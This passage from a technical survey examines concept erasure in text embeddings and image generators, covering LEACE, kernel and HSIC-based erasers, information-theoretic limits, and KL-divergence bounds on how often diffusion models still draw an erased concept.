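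These results are strong, but they do not match the theorem exactly. The protected concepts should not have changed at all, yet accuracy on the other nine kinds of object fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points in Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the text encoder, which adds a vector for each word's position and then mixes the words through self-attention, so the matrix W never receives the bare embedding c for which they computed the edit. In FLUX they edited the embedding layers instead, which avoids the position vectors, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

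Fitting LEACE to activations recorded from full prompts avoids this mismatch. But the same kind of mismatch arises when multiple edits are used together after each was fitted on the unedited generator.

A projection can also remove the intended directions from the vectors but barely affect the picture. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) project unwanted directions out of the cross-attention values in Stable Diffusion 1.4, after removing from those directions whatever they share with concepts to keep. They also tested this projection alone, without the parts of their method that search for further directions to erase. When prompts asked for a concept directly, a classifier found garbage trucks in 92% of the pictures, compared with 96.2% without the edit. The rate for Van Gogh's style fell only from 76.0% to 72%, but the rate for nudity fell from 65.2% to 2.1%.

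Garbage trucks appeared in 4% of the pictures when the search for related words was added, and in none when a search for inputs that bring the concept back was added as well. AdaVD, an older method that projects the values token by token and protects no other concepts, also eliminated garbage trucks on direct requests. All these edits are linear projections of the same values, so the large differences in results must come from which directions they remove. Saha and colleagues caution that projecting the values linearly does not imply that concepts are linear throughout the model, and suggest that nonlinear methods may work better for concepts that depend on combinations of words.

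## Would it be enough to remove the concept from every predictor's view?

LEACE leaves behind information that nonlinear predictors can use, and a stronger edit would remove that too. An edited embedding is fully independent of the concept if no predictor can use it to predict Z better than a constant guess. By the data-processing inequality, a picture that depends on the prompt only through such an embedding contains no information about whether the prompt mentioned a horse. But full independence is hard to achieve on real embeddings, and a generator using such embeddings could still draw horses.

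### Erasing with a kernel

A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two vectors. It equals the dot product of two longer vectors, whose entries, called features, are computed from the original numbers. For a vector with two numbers, a polynomial kernel of degree 2 corresponds to six features, including the product x₁x₂. In the earlier attention example, this product is 1 for every horse prompt and −1 for every other prompt. A linear eraser applied to the six features could find and remove it.

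Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) built an eraser on this idea in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. They train a classifier to predict the concept from the features while training a projection that removes one direction from the features to make the classifier's loss as high as possible. This gives edited features instead of an embedding, so they also train a small neural network to produce an embedding whose features come close to the edited ones.

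In a test on GloVe word vectors, every kernel classifier could tell male-associated from female-associated words more than 99% of the time before erasure. After erasure, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75% accuracy, depending on the kernel. But a neural network with one hidden layer was still 97% accurate, whichever kernel the eraser had used. Changing the settings of the same kernel was also enough to recover gender. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial classifier was 59% accurate with the eraser's settings and 98% accurate with different ones. Combining several kernels in the eraser did not prevent gender from being recovered.

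Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that such methods stop only attackers that are linear in the chosen features. Suppose an embedding consists of three numbers, each 1 or −1. Their product is 1 for horse prompts and −1 for the rest, and all the combinations within each group are equally likely. Every feature of degree 1 or 2 then has the same average in both groups, so an eraser with a degree-2 kernel has nothing to remove. An attacker with a degree-3 kernel can use the product of all three numbers to identify every horse prompt.

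In theory, one kernel could be enough. With a Gaussian kernel, which has infinitely many features, two groups have the same average features only if their distributions are identical. But when the Gaussian version of the method was used, an attacker with the same kernel still scored 69% on average. This is probably because edited features seldom correspond exactly to any embedding, so the neural network can only approximate them.

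### Matching whole distributions

A more direct approach is to compare the features of the edited vectors. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduce LEOPARD, which trains an orthogonal projection to make the groups' average features under Gaussian kernels as similar as possible. It works better if a variant of LEACE first removes the difference between the groups' means. The resulting edit is linear, but it can protect against nonlinear attackers if it removes enough dimensions.

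Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, uses a nonlinear edit. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the vector and functions of the label. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the label are independent. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a small neural network so that its output has a low HSIC with the concept label and a high HSIC with both the original vector and the network's input. If labels for a later task are available, such as a person's profession, the training also keeps the HSIC with those labels high.
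2. Among functions of the output that have zero covariance with the concept label, find the ones that vary most closely with the information to be kept. Their values become the input to the next round.

The rounds continue until attackers do about as well as always guessing the more common label. A single neural network, trained once without the second step, never reached that point.

The experiments used the biographies from the earlier tests and two collections of tweets whose race labels other researchers had inferred from dialect. Akbari and colleagues attacked each set of edited vectors with three training runs of a neural network and seven settings of a support vector machine, a type of kernel classifier, and reported the highest accuracy. Obliviator reduced this to about chance on all three datasets. When BERT had been fine-tuned for the task, the best competing method stayed 12 to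 14 percentage points above chance, so INLP, the only purely linear method in the comparison, stayed at least that far above it. The comparison did not include LEACE.

In this work, after a single network with four hidden layers had edited the vectors, the neural attackers scored no better than chance, but a support vector machine was still about 80% accurate. When Akbari and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions, the neural attackers matched the support vector machine's accuracy. The information had still been in the vectors, but the neural attackers had failed to learn it. An owner who tests a horse eraser with only one kind of classifier could easily conclude that the concept is gone when it isn't.

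### The cost of stronger erasure

Stronger erasure usually removes other information as well. The table shows results for BERT's vectors of the biographies. The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger. The others come from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), which compares Obliviator with the paper's own method, an autoencoder. Always guessing the most common label gives about 54% accuracy for gender and 34% for profession.

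| Edit | Gender accuracy of nonlinear attackers | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder, without profession labels | about 56% | about 74% |

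The two papers use different attackers, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, the autoencoder's result suggests that much of the accuracy lost with earlier methods could have been kept. The loss also depends on the model that produced the vectors. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator, given profession labels and vectors from the language model DeepSeek, fully erased the concept with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions.

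Some of the loss of accuracy after erasure comes from associations in the data. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of each dialect among happy and sad tweets, and erased race until attackers could predict it with 55% accuracy. When the shares were equal, accuracy at predicting sentiment fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the sad ones in the other, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. They attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how race and the vectors are related in general.

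Even a perfect eraser would lose some other information on skewed data. Suppose again that 80% of the prompts with a horse are set on a ranch, compared with 20% of the rest, and that half of all prompts mention a horse. If someone guesses the setting from a fully independent embedding, they must guess "ranch" for the same share q of prompts in both groups. At least |0.8 − q| of the guesses are then wrong for horse prompts, and at least |q − 0.2| for the others. Whatever q is, these two error rates average at least 0.3, so the setting is unrecoverable for at least 30% of prompts.

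### How much can an eraser keep?

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives a general bound. Let R be the edited version of the embedding X. Since R depends on the concept label only through X, the information that R keeps about X splits into two parts:

I(R; X) = I(R; Z) + I(R; X | Z)

Full independence makes the first part zero. The second part cannot exceed H(X | Z), the average number of bits it takes to identify the embedding once we know whether the prompt mentions a horse. So

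I(R; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

For example, suppose the only prompts are "a horse on a ranch", "a barn on a ranch", "a horse on a street" and "a taxi on a street", all equally likely. Identifying one of them takes two bits, or one bit if we already know whether it mentions a horse. An embedding that is fully independent of whether the prompt mentions a horse can therefore keep at most one bit. It reaches this limit if the eraser maps both ranch prompts to one vector and both street prompts to another.

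The paper's erasure function generalises this. It pairs each embedding in one group with an embedding in the other group that has the same probability, and sends both to the same output. This requires both groups to have the same number of embeddings and the same probabilities, in any order. If the probabilities differ, the method chooses a common output distribution and maps each group to it using a random map chosen to keep as much information as possible. Finding the best random map is computationally hard, so the paper uses an approximation.

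When the groups' distributions differ, fixed maps can't reach the bound but random maps sometimes can, although the paper suggests that none can. If there are two equally likely horse prompts and only one other prompt, an eraser can leave the two horse embeddings alone and replace the third with one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The output is then independent of the label, and anyone who knows the label can still tell which prompt the output came from, which is the condition for reaching the bound.

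However, keeping the most bits does not ensure that the eraser keeps the right ones. In the 80/20 example, the probabilities match only if the eraser pairs "a horse on a ranch" with "a taxi on a street", and "a horse on a street" with "a barn on a ranch". This keeps 0.72 bits, the most that independence allows, but guessing the setting from the output becomes a coin toss. A random map can also keep 0.72 bits and let someone guess the setting correctly 70% of the time. It has three outputs:

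- all prompts with a horse on a street, and a quarter of those with a taxi on a street;
- all prompts with a barn on a ranch, and a quarter of those with a horse on a ranch;
- everything else.

The bound treats the two maps as equally good, although a denoiser would get the setting wrong far more often with the first.

Simai and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that all the embedding's other content is independent of the concept. They use an autoencoder whose encoder produces the edited vector and whose decoder is trained to reconstruct the original from that vector and the concept label. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the HSIC between the edited vector and the label. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the edited vector is independent of the label, the vector keeps as much information as possible. The proof does not show that training will meet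 these conditions.

They also tested what happens when the assumption fails, using artificial data in which one of three hidden numbers was related to the concept. As the relation grew stronger, attackers still did no better than chance at detecting the concept, and the edited vector lost more of the related number but kept the other two almost perfectly. Such an eraser would presumably keep a prompt's colours and lighting but lose part of the distinction between ranches and streets.

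*Fundamental Limits* relies on stronger assumptions. The number of possible embeddings must be finite, and no embedding may occur both with and without the concept. The paper justifies the first assumption on the grounds that a language has finitely many words. This is reasonable for word vectors, but users of an image generator constantly write prompts that are missing from any set used to fit the method. In tests on artificial points, where the assumptions hold, the method leaked nothing about the concept, while INLP and LEACE leaked a lot. For GloVe vectors and OpenAI text vectors, the distributions had to be estimated from samples, so the exact guarantee no longer applied, but the method still leaked less than competing methods.

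### Is nonlinear erasure intractable?

The output of the erasure function in *Fundamental Limits* depends on which group an embedding belongs to, so erasing "horse" from a new prompt requires first detecting whether the prompt includes a horse. *LEACE* makes a similar observation in support of the conjecture that no tractable method can stop every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without damaging the rest of the embedding, unless we know in detail how the data was generated.

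The argument is that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, which can be intractable. An embedding could contain the concept in encrypted form. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key could decode it in a reasonable time. Someone trying to erase the concept without the key would not know which changes would remove it, so they would have to delete everything that might contain it. Replacing every embedding with the same vector would work, but prompts would then have no effect on the images.

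If a known algorithm generates the data, it may be possible to cut the link between the concept and the embedding directly. The owner of an image generator knows the text encoder and could, for instance, delete the word "horse" from each prompt before encoding it. That removes the word's contribution, but if horse prompts mention ranches more often than other prompts do, the remaining text still contains information about Z.

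The conjecture concerns the worst case, and encryption is a poor model of what a text encoder does. The denoiser can draw horses on request, so at least the information it uses must be easy for it to extract. Full independence would also require removing information that the denoiser never learned to use. The results from Obliviator and the autoencoder are encouraging, but they do not refute the conjecture. Both methods were tested against a limited set of attackers, and Akbari and colleagues describe a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

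### Equal rates can be high rates

Suppose someone does achieve full independence. Before the edit, the generator draws a horse for 90% of the prompts that mention one and for 10% of the others. After the edit, the picture is independent of Z, so the two rates must be equal:

P(horse in the picture | Z = 1) = P(horse in the picture | Z = 0)

The common rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the eraser replaces every embedding with the one for "an empty room", the generator will draw hardly any horses. If it replaces every embedding with the one for "a horse on a ranch", nearly every picture will show a horse. Both edits achieve full independence, and therefore linear guardedness.

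An intermediate case could mislead an owner who looks only at horse prompts. Suppose 250 of 1,000 prompts mention a horse. Before the edit, the generator draws 225 horses for those prompts and 75 for the other 750, or 300 in total. If the rate after the edit is 30% for both groups, it draws 75 horses for the first group and 225 for the second. The rate for horse prompts has fallen by two thirds, but the total is still 300, and most of the horses are now in pictures whose prompts didn't mention one.

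Keeping horses out of pictures doesn't require full independence, either. If a generator drew a zebra whenever the prompt mentioned a horse, and never otherwise, you could predict Z perfectly from its pictures even if it never drew a horse. The SDXL experiment that swapped horses and motorcycles came close to this for prompts that asked for a horse.

It also matters here that LEACE, as noted earlier, leaves the overall average embedding unchanged. If p is the share of fitting prompts that mention a horse, μ₀ is the average without a horse and δ is the difference between the class means, the overall average is

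μ = μ₀ + pδ

LEACE moves the averages of both groups to the overall mean μ, so each then includes a fraction p of the difference that a horse makes, where p is the share of fitting prompts with horses. If the owner fits the edit to equal numbers of prompts with and without horses, both averages end up halfway between their original positions. A barn prompt with no horse will therefore typically move towards "horse". If horses are rare in the fitting set, p is small and this shift nearly disappears.

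The owner could avoid the effect by also subtracting pδ from every edited vector, which would move both means to μ₀. Linear guardedness would still hold, because adding the same constant to every vector does not change the difference between the means. The extra shift would add p²‖δ‖² to the mean squared change. A denoiser that responds to the direction of δ might well draw fewer horses after the shift. The LEACE theorem gives no reason to prefer the shifted edit, since both edits satisfy the same condition on linear predictors.

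### Horses that do not come from the prompt embedding

Erasing a concept from the embedding doesn't change the denoiser's weights, which still contain what it learned from pictures of horses. Given an empty prompt, a generator draws a variety of things like those in its training data, including some horses. It can also draw a horse from an edited embedding that carries no information about whether the picture should contain one. The denoiser then draws whatever usually appears in similar pictures, so it may add a horse to a picture of a ranch.

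Classifier-free guidance also uses the unprompted prediction at every step, so its effect on whether a horse appears depends on how the edited prompt compares with the empty one. If the edited embedding makes a horse slightly more likely than the empty prompt does, guidance amplifies the difference, and if it makes a horse less likely, guidance pushes the picture away from horses. Both can happen even with full independence, which constrains only how edited prompts with the word "horse" compare with edited prompts without it.

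The starting noise influences which picture the denoiser produces. Some starting noises lead to a horse on a ranch and others to an empty field. Researchers have found that models can still reproduce images of an erased concept from some starting noises.

Many generators also accept a picture as input. They add noise to it and then denoise it, which preserves much of the original layout. A user could upload a photograph of a horse with the prompt "a watercolour painting". The prompt has Z = 0 and its embedding may contain nothing about horses, but the result will probably be a watercolour of a horse. If users upload horse pictures more often when their prompts mention horses, the finished picture is no longer even independent of Z, because information about Z reaches the denoiser through the uploaded picture.

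Associated content in the prompt is a different problem. "A cowboy in the saddle at sunset" doesn't contain the word "horse", but a picture of it almost has to include one. Full independence weakens associated content only to the extent that the content helps to predict Z. People who write "saddle" may see no need to add "horse", so saddles might be about equally common in prompts with and without the word "horse". An eraser could then leave the saddle intact, and the denoiser would still draw a horse.

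The owner could handle some of these cases by changing the label Z to record whether the unedited generator draws a horse for the prompt, rather than whether the prompt mentions one. "A cowboy in the saddle" would then usually have Z = 1. Independence from this new label would make horses equally common in pictures for prompts with Z = 1 and Z = 0, but it would not determine how common they are.

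### When equal rates are the aim

Much of the research on concept erasure is about fairness, where independence is often what people want. Suppose a company uses edited vectors of people's biographies to recommend them for jobs, and wants to recommend women and men at equal rates. If the vectors are fully independent of gender, any classifier that uses only those vectors will meet this standard. The rates need only be equal, and a rate of zero would make the system useless to the company.

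In experiments on text, stronger erasure brought the rates closer together. Akbari and colleagues tested a classifier that predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user. In one of the collections of tweets, erasure with Obliviator reduced the difference between its prediction rates for the two dialects from 0.219 to 0.006. For the biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger added up the differences between women and men over all 28 professions. When LEOPARD kept 350 dimensions, this total fell from 0.57 to 0.43, and the accuracy for professions fell from 79.5% to 72.7%. Keeping only 50 dimensions reduced the total to 0.29 and the accuracy to 54.1%.

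The owner of an image generator might also want equal rates, with women appearing as often in pictures of nurses as in pictures of engineers. Making the gender shown independent of the profession would achieve that. But it wouldn't be enough for an owner who wants women in half of the pictures, because the rates would also be equal if every nurse and engineer shown were a man.

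## Can a limit on the denoiser's output become a limit on the picture?

Two prompts can produce horses at the same rate even when that rate is high, so an owner who wants few horses has to compare the edited prompt with one that already produces few. Suppose the reference prompt is "a barn on a ranch", and one in a thousand of its pictures shows a horse. If the denoiser makes almost the same predictions for the edited "a horse on a ranch" as for the reference prompt, horses should be almost as rare. For samplers that add fresh noise at every step, a short derivation gives an explicit limit on how often horses appear.

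### From one step to the finished picture

The score of a noisy latent z is the gradient of its log-probability, ∇ log p_t(z), which points towards more probable latents. A denoiser that predicts noise also supplies the score, s = −ε/σ_t, where σ_t is the noise level at time t. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, describe generation as a random process that runs backwards in time from pure noise:

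dz = [f(z, t) − g(t)² · s(z, t, c)] dt + g(t) dw

The term f is fixed and doesn't depend on the prompt, dw is a tiny amount of Gaussian noise, and g(t) sets how much of that noise the sampler adds. The prompt embedding c enters the equation only through the score.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = E_P[log(P(x)/Q(x))]

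It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and swapping P and Q usually changes its value. Let P be the distribution of pictures for the edited prompt c, and Q the distribution for the reference prompt r. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Start both prompts from the same latent and take one step of length h. The sampler adds Gaussian noise with variance g²h to each coordinate, and the centres of the two resulting distributions differ by g²h(s_c − s_r). For two Gaussians with equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance, which is ½g²h‖s_c − s_r‖².
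2. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between the two complete runs is the sum of these terms, averaged over the latents that the edited prompt's run visits. Both runs begin with the same kind of noise, so the start adds nothing. As the steps get shorter, the sum becomes an integral. This continuous version is a consequence of Girsanov's theorem.
3. The final latent is only the last point of a run, and ignoring the earlier points cannot increase the divergence. Neither can the autoencoder, which treats both latents in the same way.

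The result is

KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ ½ ∫ g(t)² · E‖s(z_t, t, c) − s(z_t, t, r)‖² dt

Song and colleagues use the same argument to compare a generator's pictures with its training data. *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023) states the argument for any two processes with the same start and the same noise, which is the form needed to compare two prompts. Girsanov's theorem also requires that the two scores not differ too much, but *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (2022) explains how an approximation argument can give the same kind of bound when this condition fails. The denoiser does not have to be accurate, because the comparison is between two runs of the same network.

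Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in the probability of any event A:

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q)/2)

If the KL divergence is 0.02, the probability that the picture shows a horse differs between the edited prompt and the reference by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the reference gives a horse 0.1% of the time, the edited prompt gives one at most 10.1% of the time.

Pinsker's inequality is wasteful for rare events. If p is the edited prompt's horse rate and q is the reference rate, the data-processing inequality also gives

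p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q)

For the same numbers, this limits p to about 1.2%.

### How close do the predictions have to be?

A KL divergence of 0.02 spread over 50 steps allows an average of 0.0004 per step, so the two prompts' centres in step 1 can differ by only about 0.028 standard deviations of the added noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the latent has 16,384 numbers, so the noise added in one step has a total length of about 128 standard deviations, which is about 4,500 times the allowed difference.

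Classifier-free guidance loosens the limit on the picture. When we compare two prompts at the same latent, the empty-prompt predictions cancel, and the guidance scale multiplies the difference between the prompted ones. A common scale of 7.5 therefore multiplies the squared difference by 7.5², or about 56. If the runs visit similar latents with and without guidance, the limit on the KL divergence rises from 0.02 to about 1.13. Pinsker's inequality then allows a horse rate of up to 75%, and the sharper inequality allows up to 24%.

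The last steps are also a problem, because the score is the predicted noise divided by the noise level. As the noise level approaches zero, a fixed difference between two noise predictions becomes a huge difference between scores. Mathematical analyses usually stop slightly before the end for this reason, and many samplers add no noise in their final step. The bound then covers a slightly noisy version of the latent, and the last step needs a separate argument.

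However, the bound can be far too pessimistic. It compares complete runs, but only the finished pictures matter, and different runs can lead to the same distribution of pictures. In *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) split the error in a denoiser's score into two perpendicular parts: a gradient, which moves probability from some latents to others, and a remainder, which circulates probability without changing how much there is at any latent. They prove a tighter bound that counts only the gradient.

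In Khelifa and colleagues' experiments on small pictures of clothing, the estimated gradient part of the error had a rank correlation of 0.96 to 0.97 with a standard measure of picture quality. The full error had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.94, depending on the size of the network. They also prove that a large error in the score never guarantees, by itself, any difference in the final distribution. They compare a trained denoiser with a perfect one, but the same reasoning should apply to one denoiser with two prompts, so a large difference between its predictions doesn't prove that the pictures differ.

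### From the embedding to the predictions

An eraser changes the embedding, so its owner also needs to know how strongly the denoiser responds to such a change. A Lipschitz constant L(t) would provide this:

‖s(z, t, c) − s(z, t, r)‖ ≤ L(t) · ‖c − r‖

Combining this with the KL bound and Pinsker's inequality, at guidance scale γ, gives

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ (γ/2) · ‖c − r‖ · √(∫ g(t)² L(t)² dt)

The horse rate would then be nearly the same for any two embeddings that are close enough. An owner could use this kind of guarantee, but only with a value for L(t).

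No single constant works for every possible embedding. The attention head in the earlier example outputs sigmoid(k·x₁) · x₂, and at x₁ = 0 its sensitivity to x₁ is k·x₂/4, which grows without limit as x₂ grows. For embeddings of limited size, we could compute a constant for each layer and multiply them, but the product soon becomes too large to be useful. Even with a constant of 2 per layer, it exceeds 1,000 after ten layers. Measuring the denoiser's response on many pairs of prompts doesn't help either, because it shows only that L(t) is at least as large as the largest response measured.

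### Samplers that add no fresh noise

Many fast samplers, including the popular DDIM, are deterministic once they have drawn the starting noise. Step 1 of the derivation fails for these samplers because each prompt leads from a given latent to a single next latent, and the KL divergence between two different points is infinite.

*Unified Convergence Analysis for Score-Based Diffusion Models with Deterministic Samplers* (Li, Di and Gu, 2024) shows that the problem is more than a gap in the proof. It gives a one-dimensional example in which two smooth scores differ by at most ε at every point and time. However small ε is, the probability of some event differs by at least 1/(4π), or about 8 percentage points, between the two final distributions.

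A tiny push that changes direction over very short distances can have this effect, because it can squeeze neighbouring runs together. A bound for deterministic samplers therefore has to limit how quickly the difference between the scores varies, as well as its size. Li and colleagues do this with the divergence of the score, which measures how much it spreads neighbouring latents apart. Lu, Zheng and colleagues control first-, second- and third-order errors in *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022).

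Another approach is to follow the edited prompt and the reference prompt from the same starting noise. Suppose their predictions push the latents apart by at most δ per step, and each step also stretches existing distances by at most a factor K. After N steps, the latents are at most

δ · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(N−1))

apart. With K = 1.1 and 50 steps, that is about 1,160δ. Some published bounds have the same weakness, and *Convergence Analysis of Probability Flow ODE for Score-based Generative Models* (2024) cites one in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the process. Besides, this calculation limits the distance between two latents. To get a limit on the horse rate, the owner would also have to show that the reference pictures are not close to looking like pictures of horses.

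### Why the bound works against LEACE

LEACE changes the embeddings as little as linear guardedness allows, but the unedited prompt is for a horse. Suppose Q is the original prompt instead of the reference prompt, and it gives a horse 95% of the time. If the KL divergence between the edited and original pictures is 0.08, then by Pinsker's inequality the rates differ by at most 20 percentage points, so the edited prompt must still give a horse at least 75% of the time.

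So the smoother the denoiser, the more likely a small edit is to fail. An eraser must change the distribution of pictures by a KL divergence of at least 1.4 to bring the rate down from 95% to 10%. LEACE could still do this, because its edit is smallest only on average over the fitting prompts, and the denoiser may respond strongly to the direction it removes. But the theorem doesn't establish how strong that response is. If it is weak, it would be unsurprising that SANA kept drawing horses after LEACE at β = 1.

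Linear guardedness doesn't bring the edited prompt close to a reference prompt either. In the earlier attention example, the class means are equal, but each horse vector is a distance of 2 from the nearest vector without a horse, as (1, 1) is from (1, −1). Multiplying all the vectors by 100 would keep the means equal but increase this distance to 200.

A guarantee for users has to hold for each prompt separately. Suppose the KL divergence from the matching reference prompt averages 0.02 over all edited horse prompts, and every reference rate is 0.1%. Because the square root is concave, the average horse rate is still at most 10.1%. But one prompt in 350 could have a divergence of 6.9, which is enough for it to produce a horse every time, and a user who found that prompt could keep reusing it.

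### Measuring the difference between predictions

Information theory uses nearly the same integral to measure how much a prompt determines a picture. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, show that the mutual information between a picture X and a prompt Y is

I(X; Y) = ½ ∫ E‖ε(x_α) − ε(x_α | y)‖² dα

where x_α is the picture with noise added, α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, and the two predictions are those of ideal denoisers without and with the prompt. In the usual diffusion processes, g(t)² dt/σ_t² is the size of the change in α. The formula is therefore the right-hand side of the KL bound, with the empty prompt as the reference, averaged over prompts. For ideal denoisers the bound becomes an equality, as Song and colleagues proved.

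The owner could measure how much information a single word adds by comparing the denoiser's predictions with and without that word, keeping the rest of the prompt in both. For "a horse on a ranch", this would show how much "horse" adds to "on a ranch". Kong and colleagues tested this measure on real photographs with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They ran the generator backwards from a photograph to noise, removed a word from the caption and generated the picture again. Over whole pictures, the word's information predicted the size of the change much better than the model's attention to the word did.

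In one photograph of a woman in a hospital, removing "bed" from the caption had no effect because the model supplied a bed anyway. "Horse" might likewise carry little information in "a cowboy riding a horse". A low value would then mean that the rest of the prompt is enough to produce the horse, not that the picture has no horse. *DiffusionPID* (2024) separates the information two words share from what each adds alone and what they add only together, which could help an owner find such cases.

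These measurements cannot provide a guarantee. Real denoisers are not ideal, and Kong and colleagues note that their estimate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true information. After an erasure edit, the estimate instead measures how strongly the denoiser responds to the edited embedding, because the frozen denoiser never learned to make the best predictions from such embeddings. That response can be weak even if the embedding contains a lot of information about horses, but it is the more useful quantity for an owner who cares about pictures.

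### Semantic Surgery

In *Semantic Surgery*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to prove a guarantee of the right form. Their method subtracts the embedding of the empty prompt from the embedding of "horse" to get a concept direction. It uses the cosine between this direction and the prompt's embedding to estimate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the concept is present. It then multiplies the direction by that estimate and subtracts the result from the prompt's embedding.

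The completeness theorem compares the result with the embedding of an ideal prompt, which is the same prompt without the concept. It rests on these assumptions:

- The cosine reliably separates prompts with the concept from prompts without it, so the estimated presence is wrong by at most a small amount d, except in rare cases.
- With the correct presence, the subtraction gives an embedding within a distance ξ of the ideal one.
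- The probability that the concept appears in the picture is Lipschitz in the embedding, with constant λ.

Apart from the rare cases, the horse rate is then at most λ(ξ + d‖Δe‖), where ‖Δe‖ is the length of the concept direction. The proof also assumes that the ideal prompt never produces the concept. Xiong and colleagues give a counterexample in which the prompt "a road" still produced trees after they erased "tree". A correct version of the theorem would add the ideal prompt's own rate to the limit.

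The other assumptions have uneven support. Xiong and colleagues tested the first on four concepts, such as "chair" and "red", with 100 prompts of each kind, and the cosines separated well. Those prompts named the concept or a close synonym, so the test doesn't cover a prompt like "a cowboy in the saddle at sunset". For the second, they cite the method's success at erasing objects, which the theorem is supposed to explain. The third is the hardest to check. The Lipschitz formula above would give λ if the denoiser's constant were known and the sampler added noise, but the experiments used DDIM, which doesn't add noise.

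The method works well in practice. Before the edit, a detector found horses in 100% of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from simple prompts and 96% of those it made from paraphrased prompts. After the edit, it found none in either set. Accuracy on the nine other kinds of object fell from 86.2% to 82.2%. These results include an optional step that the theorem doesn't cover, in which a detector checks the picture and triggers a stronger edit if it finds the concept. Averaged over ten kinds of object, the erased concept still appeared for 2.0% of the paraphrased prompts with this step and 6.4% without it. In a test on nudity, the number of exposed body parts detected fell from 751 to 1 with the step and to 47 without it.

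### Theorems about mutual information

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduce SCORE, a method that works with the pictures directly. It trains a discriminator to tell from a picture whether the prompt mentioned the concept, and fine-tunes the generator to defeat it. If the method succeeds completely, the pictures contain no information about whether the prompt mentioned the concept. Horses, for example, would appear equally often whether or not the prompt mentioned one, but they could still appear often. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that the concept cannot be generated, as Fu and colleagues claim it does.

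Several of the theorems are also wrong as stated. One of them limits the information that remains to log(1/(1 − 2e)), where e is the error rate of the best possible discriminator. The limit should shrink as the discriminator gets worse, but this one rises from zero for a perfect discriminator to infinity as e approaches 0.5, which is chance. If half of the prompts mention a horse and e is 0.1, the formula gives a limit of 0.32 bits, but the pictures must contain at least 0.53 bits. The mistake is in the proof's use of Fano's inequality, which gives an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty when a lower bound is needed. When half of the prompts mention a horse, a correct limit is 1 − 2e bits.

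Conditional leakage can occur in the pictures as well as in the vectors. This contradicts another theorem, which states that if the pictures are independent of one concept, they stay independent of it when the prompt also contains a second, unrelated concept. Suppose that horses and ranches occur independently, each in half of the prompts, and that the generator draws a horse for "a horse on a street" and "a barn on a ranch" but not for "a horse on a ranch" or "a taxi on a street". It then draws a horse half the time whether or not the prompt mentions one, so the presence of a horse in the picture is independent of the label until we know the setting, at which point we can work out the label with certainty.

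A lemma extends the guarantee to prompts written by an attacker. Its proof assumes that these prompts produce the same distribution of pictures as the original ones, but an attacker tries to write prompts that produce a different one.

### Matching the final output

In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) retrain the generator so that, from the same starting noise, its final latent for "a horse on a ranch" matches the original generator's final latent for the empty prompt. A second term in the objective keeps its pictures for other prompts the same as before. Because the objective compares only the final latents, it doesn't penalise runs that reach the same picture through different intermediate latents.

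Their derivation starts from the KL divergence between the edited generator's pictures of the concept and the original generator's unprompted pictures. This would limit the horse rate through Pinsker's inequality. But the method is designed for FLUX, whose sampler is deterministic, so the KL divergence for a given starting noise is infinite unless the two outputs are identical. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the final latent has a little Gaussian noise with variance σ². The limit is then the average of

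‖F_edited(noise, prompt) − F_original(noise, empty prompt)‖² / (2σ²)

where F is the complete generation process. As a training objective this works for any σ, because σ only rescales the loss. As a guarantee it has no definite value, since halving σ makes the limit four times as large and the real sampler adds no such noise. An owner could make the assumption true by adding noise to the final latent, but a useful limit would then require either very similar latents or visibly noisy pictures.

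The choice of reference also matters, because the empty prompt sometimes produces a horse. Training lowers the average difference over a set of prompts and starting noises, so it doesn't limit how often a horse appears for each prompt. In tests on FLUX.1-Schnell, the erased concept was still recognisable in 43% of pictures for guns, knives and drugs, 10% for fictional characters and 1% for art styles. With the best competing method, guns, knives and drugs were still recognisable in 78% of pictures.

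### Editing the score instead of the embedding

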